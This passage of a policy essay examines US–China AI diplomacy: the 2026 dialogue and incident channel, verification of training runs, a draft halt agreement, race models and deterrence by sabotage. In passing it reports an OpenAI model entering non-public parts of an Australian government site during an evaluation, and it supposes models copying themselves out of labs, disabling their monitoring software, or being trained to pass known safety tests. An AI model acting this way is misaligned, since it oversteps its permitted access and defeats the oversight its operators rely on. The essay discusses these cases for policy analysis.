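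Daley calls such warning a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but one that two competitors might accept. Each would be less likely to be surprised by the other and spend heavily on an emergency programme to catch up. The bargain works only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, because a country that thought it could win outright would have no reason to warn the other.

Monitors would learn much more than the size of a training run. Chip counts, network traffic and idle time could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work. Regular reports could reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. The monitoring state could keep the records and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the monitored state would have to worry about secrets that nobody can extract from them today.

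Daley argues that AI makes the transparency–security trade-off worse over time. A country that fears spying releases fewer records, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, and closer monitoring increases the fear of spying. Better technology can speed up this cycle as well as slow it down.

Suppose inspectors need five kinds of record to be confident about a training run, and the laboratory can safely release seven. Better software lets the inspectors manage with four, but it also lets them deduce so many other secrets from each record that the laboratory will release only three. That is too few for an agreement, even though inspection has become more powerful.

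This depends on which number falls faster, and Daley does not show that the second must. Engineers can also design a monitor to reveal less, as they did with the factory sensor under the INF Treaty. Daley wants a similar system for AI, one that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country confirm what leaves the building. Researchers have tried this on six small tasks, but nobody has tested it against a hostile state. It also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with what they had learned elsewhere.

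Monitors would also have to detect a secret run quickly. Daley writes that if they discover it after the laboratory has finished and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. They would have to watch continuously, and the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to respond.

Daley suggests starting with joint technical tests before either government has fixed its position. One precedent is the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of tests in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies find out what each method can detect, how much information it leaks and how soon it gives warning.

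## Is AI diplomacy turning from limits to mutual visibility?

The United States and China have agreed to much less than Daley's idea of declaring training runs. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Neither arrangement limits what a country may build or lets an inspector into a data centre. In that respect the diplomacy looks more like Open Skies than like the disarmament plans that preceded it. But the two governments did not give up limits, because they had never negotiated any.

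### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a study from the Washington research organisation Brookings, calls the meeting a "mismatch". Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department brought a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

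That November, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their officials held no second round of talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round.

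President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The talks planned for September would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the world's two leading AI powers.

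Bessent asked for openness about accidents but not for limits on the speed of AI development. Trump had resisted calls to slow development because he thought this would help China catch up. The US also kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade consultations gives the subject powerful sponsors on both sides, but it also puts economic officials in charge of a technical problem, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their work. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

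### One agreement with two names

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next day China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical.

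Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The American name for the dialogue therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

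Neither government defined what counts as an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as "light on details" and reports a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

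Bessent gave some details of the American plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention either subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, what they would report through it or what should happen after an alert.

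Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, at a summit of Pacific governments in Shenzhen. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks, and Trump opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. China's foreign ministry did not describe any safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round they had promised for November, and neither government had made the alert threshold public by the time the leaders met.

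The Shenzhen meeting did produce something closer to a limit. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad promise but perhaps not the narrow one. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

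| Subject | What it would do | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Let officials compare views | A public agenda that both governments share |
| Incident channel | Give warning of accidents | Staff, a threshold and a procedure after an alert |
| Exchange of testing practice | Show how each side checks its models | Any public Chinese commitment |
| Humans in military decisions | Limit how armed forces use AI | An agreed scope and a way to check |

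The only real limit in the table is on use, and it is the hardest to verify because a foreign satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or a computer chose it.

### The limits that exist only on paper

Eisenhower's 1955 plan interrupted nine years of negotiations over how to cut armies and abolish nuclear weapons, just as delegates had nearly agreed on force levels. Nobody can redirect AI diplomacy in the same way, because no government has put a capability cap, an agreed limit on how powerful an AI system may be, into an official negotiation with its rival. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps, and employees of leading American laboratories have called for "pacing the frontier", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

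The fullest proposal is the draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published in November 2025. They think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely and that a mistake could kill everyone. Their draft would stop work towards it until people know how to do it safely, under a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI systems.

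The draft relies on three main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and let inspectors monitor them.
- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a monitored data centre.
- Governments must ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

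The draft's chip threshold follows from its cap on training. At the speed used in the previous section, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster too small to monitor could not easily break the cap. A cluster of 100,000 would need seven hours, which is why the draft puts large clusters under constant monitoring.

Research is banned because better training methods would otherwise make the cap ineffective within a few years. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after four years what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. That is close to 10²⁶ operations, a level that many of the leading models of 2026 did not reach.

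The ban on research makes the agreement much more intrusive than a count of chips. Inspectors would have to know what thousands of scientists were working on, and research can produce new ideas without large, visible facilities. The draft does avoid the worst problem of nuclear elimination, since nobody would have to find and destroy every existing model. It resembles the Western offer of 1957 to stop making new material for bombs while each country kept its arsenal.

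A halt would also preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a freeze on missiles until it had caught up, and China might feel the same about chips and models. But a country that expects to lose the race to superintelligence may prefer that nobody finish it. The researchers admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and Trump's opposition to slowing down supports their view.

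The United States already limits Chinese AI by restricting the chips that China can buy. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened these rules and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. In practice, mutual visibility would therefore accompany either one-sided American limits or limits agreed by both countries, and only the first combination has official support in Washington.

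### A warning that took three months

An incident channel would have to handle accidents like one in Australia. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

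Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers instead, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from American servers, and could not have told from the traffic alone whether a spy or a badly supervised experiment had caused it. The Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao's institute at Tsinghua, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued similarly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

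A quick message from Washington might calm such a crisis, but the US government would first have to know what had happened. In the Australian case, the delay began inside the company. A channel between governments cannot shorten that delay unless national law also requires laboratories to report within hours or days. The American and Soviet governments had less of this problem in 1955 because their own armed forces owned the bombers.

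The two sides also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Suppose American laboratories record 2,000 incidents a year, of which ten could look like an attack on China. If Washington reported them all, Chinese officials would receive about 40 alerts a week and would soon stop reading them carefully. A rule that caught nine of the ten serious cases and 2 per cent of the others would produce about 49 alerts a year. Roughly one in five alerts would be serious, and one serious case would go unreported.

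A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for specifying which incidents countries must report. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war, and to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, but Washington and Beijing could start with a short list of incidents, such as a model entering the other country's computers or copying itself out of a laboratory.

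Even a prompt alert may not convince the government that receives it, because a government whose hackers were caught could claim that a model had escaped. An alert would be more believable if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, or if it came with logs. But a laboratory would want to withhold technical details like logs until it had repaired the flaw.

### Calmer estimates and regular contact

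Visibility might also reduce the pressure to plan for the worst, as the Americans did when they overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960. Chinese planners know that American laboratories have unreleased models, but not how good those models are. American planners disagree about how much computing capacity China has. Each government can justify a crash programme by citing the upper end of its estimates of the other's capabilities.

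An incident channel would do little about this, since it reveals accidents, not strength. Exchanges on testing might do somewhat more. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. For example, one country might give the other a test for whether a model tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Each could run the test on its own models and keep the scores private. Neither would learn how capable the other's models were, but both would know that the other could check for the problem. However, a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it.

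The Center for American Progress, another Washington research organisation, has argued for discussing loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. This is a good subject for rivals because neither gains if either one loses control of a system, whereas American bombers protected the United States by threatening the Soviet Union. The subject still involves competition, because a laboratory that learns to control its models better can also give them more important work.

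Chinese officials have expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced AI models, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in ThePrint. Samm Sacks of New America, a policy research group, told the same outlet that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, though she expected limited results.

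*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that regular contact between Washington and Beijing may matter more than anything officials say at a single meeting. A telephone line is of little use if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who know each other from routine meetings are more likely to answer, though they still need their leaders' permission. Routine contact under the Open Skies Treaty, however, did not keep Russia or the United States in it.

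### How knowing more can make a race worse

The most obvious objection to visibility without limits is that AI systems would keep becoming more powerful while the two governments watched. Missile forces did the same for almost twelve years between the first satellite photographs and the first limits. A government worried about what AI will be able to do in 2028 gains little from an accurate report of what it could do last month. But satellites later made it possible to verify limits, so the objection is stronger against visibility as a final goal than as a first step.

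Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found a less obvious danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Care also slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins.

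Suppose two teams each think losing the race would be as bad as a disaster. If both know that one is ahead by 0.1, the leader can take only 0.1 of care, because with any more, the other team could overtake it by taking almost none. At that level of care, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the lead is 0.6, the leader can take more care, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

Now suppose that neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, only that each could be anywhere between 0 and 2. A team that cuts its care from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But its AI is less safe, so its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 49.4 per cent. Both teams therefore take full care and there is no disaster. If they had learned each other's skill before choosing, the average chance of disaster would have been about 42 per cent.

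The example depends on strong assumptions, including that the winner takes everything and that the teams hate losing as much as they hate catastrophe. If each team thought losing was only half as bad as catastrophe, a team leading by 0.1 could set its level of care at 0.2, so talks that reduce hostility would help. Real governments also do not assume that a rival they know little about is average, and in 1960 the US Air Force assumed something much worse. The model is a poor argument for secrecy in general, but it gives a reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead when the race is close. Incident reports and shared tests reveal less about who is ahead than lists of training runs would.

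### Theft, sabotage and the leader's reluctance

Detailed disclosure could also help a rival steal a model or wreck a training run. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They argued that a great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It could spy on the project, secretly disrupt the training run by hacking, or, if that failed, attack the data centres and their power supply. If every government knew this, none would expect to win by rushing. The three men called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

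The plan needs visibility because a government that cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one might attack the wrong site or fail to act in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommended more transparency about data centres, clear warnings of how a conflict could escalate, and sites far from cities.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage reverses Schelling's. He thought that nuclear forces an enemy could easily destroy made both sides less safe, and that hidden submarines could be good for everyone. Under deterrence by sabotage, AI projects must remain vulnerable, so a well-hidden data centre threatens peace. The two views conflict because a country needs its nuclear forces to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, but it can retaliate against sabotage without its newest AI model.

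Threatening sabotage is still risky despite that difference. A government would have to judge, on incomplete evidence and possibly within weeks, how close its rival was to a decisive lead. It might attack another great power over a false alarm, or wait until the rival had already copied the finished model. An attack might also achieve little, because a laboratory that saves its unfinished model every few hours could lose a building and resume the work elsewhere, though more slowly if it had few spare chips.

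A list of data centres would therefore reassure a government that accepted deterrence by sabotage, but alarm one that hoped to escape that threat. Most of the sites are visible from space anyway, so the list would help a saboteur less than details of a laboratory's security, its power supply or the timing of a training run.

The country in the lead has the least reason to take these risks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the United States showed China how its best models worked, it would give away part of that lead. Even showing only how far ahead it was might encourage China to spend more or to steal. In 1955 the United States was also in the lead, but it had less to lose from openness because foreigners could already photograph most of the country.

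A leader in AI might still want information about its rival and be willing to give something in return. If it were confident that the rival was a year behind, it could take more time over safety. It also has reason to care about the rival's accidents, which can harm it too. Both reasons favour a narrow exchange of information, but they would hardly persuade an American laboratory to open its training runs to Chinese inspectors.

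### China's suspicion and Khrushchev's

Before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted them because it feared losing its lead, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times 2026). They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the outcome of the talks. In their view, the United States discusses shared AI dangers as part of a policy of containing China. State media are a poor guide to what officials privately believe, but the Commerce Department's new chip rules in November gave the commentators some support.

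Khrushchev similarly suspected in 1955 that the stronger country was using the language of peace to keep its advantage. In both cases the United States was ahead and preferred openness to agreed limits, while the weaker country talked more about common rules. Xi, for example, called for shared governance and technical standards in Shanghai in July. Such rules are much vaguer than the force levels the Soviet Union had accepted, and they would not necessarily restrain China's own laboratories.

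However, Eisenhower asked to fly over the whole Soviet Union, while Bessent asked only for a message when something went wrong. China could accept the channel because it would expose very little. China mainly fears export controls, which it cannot escape by refusing to talk. Khrushchev, by contrast, could keep American cameras out by rejecting Open Skies, at least until the U-2 was ready.

| | 1955 | 2026 |
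|---|---|---|
| Earlier negotiations on limits | Nine years of talks on armies and nuclear weapons | None on the capability of AI |
| American proposal | Military blueprints and unlimited photography | Alerts about serious incidents |
| Who held the information | Armed forces and governments | Mostly private companies |
| Main danger | A surprise attack | Accidents, misuse and a rival's decisive lead |
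| Rival's answer | Refusal | Acceptance, with the details unsettled |

China's objection would become much more like Khrushchev's if Washington asked for more information. An inventory of Chinese chips could show American officials which smuggling routes to close and which military laboratories to watch. Beijing would have little reason to provide it without something in return, such as looser export controls or a limit that also applied to American companies. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to the export controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle. The Americans have so far kept the two separate, which helped them reach the September agreement but will make it harder to get China to reveal more.
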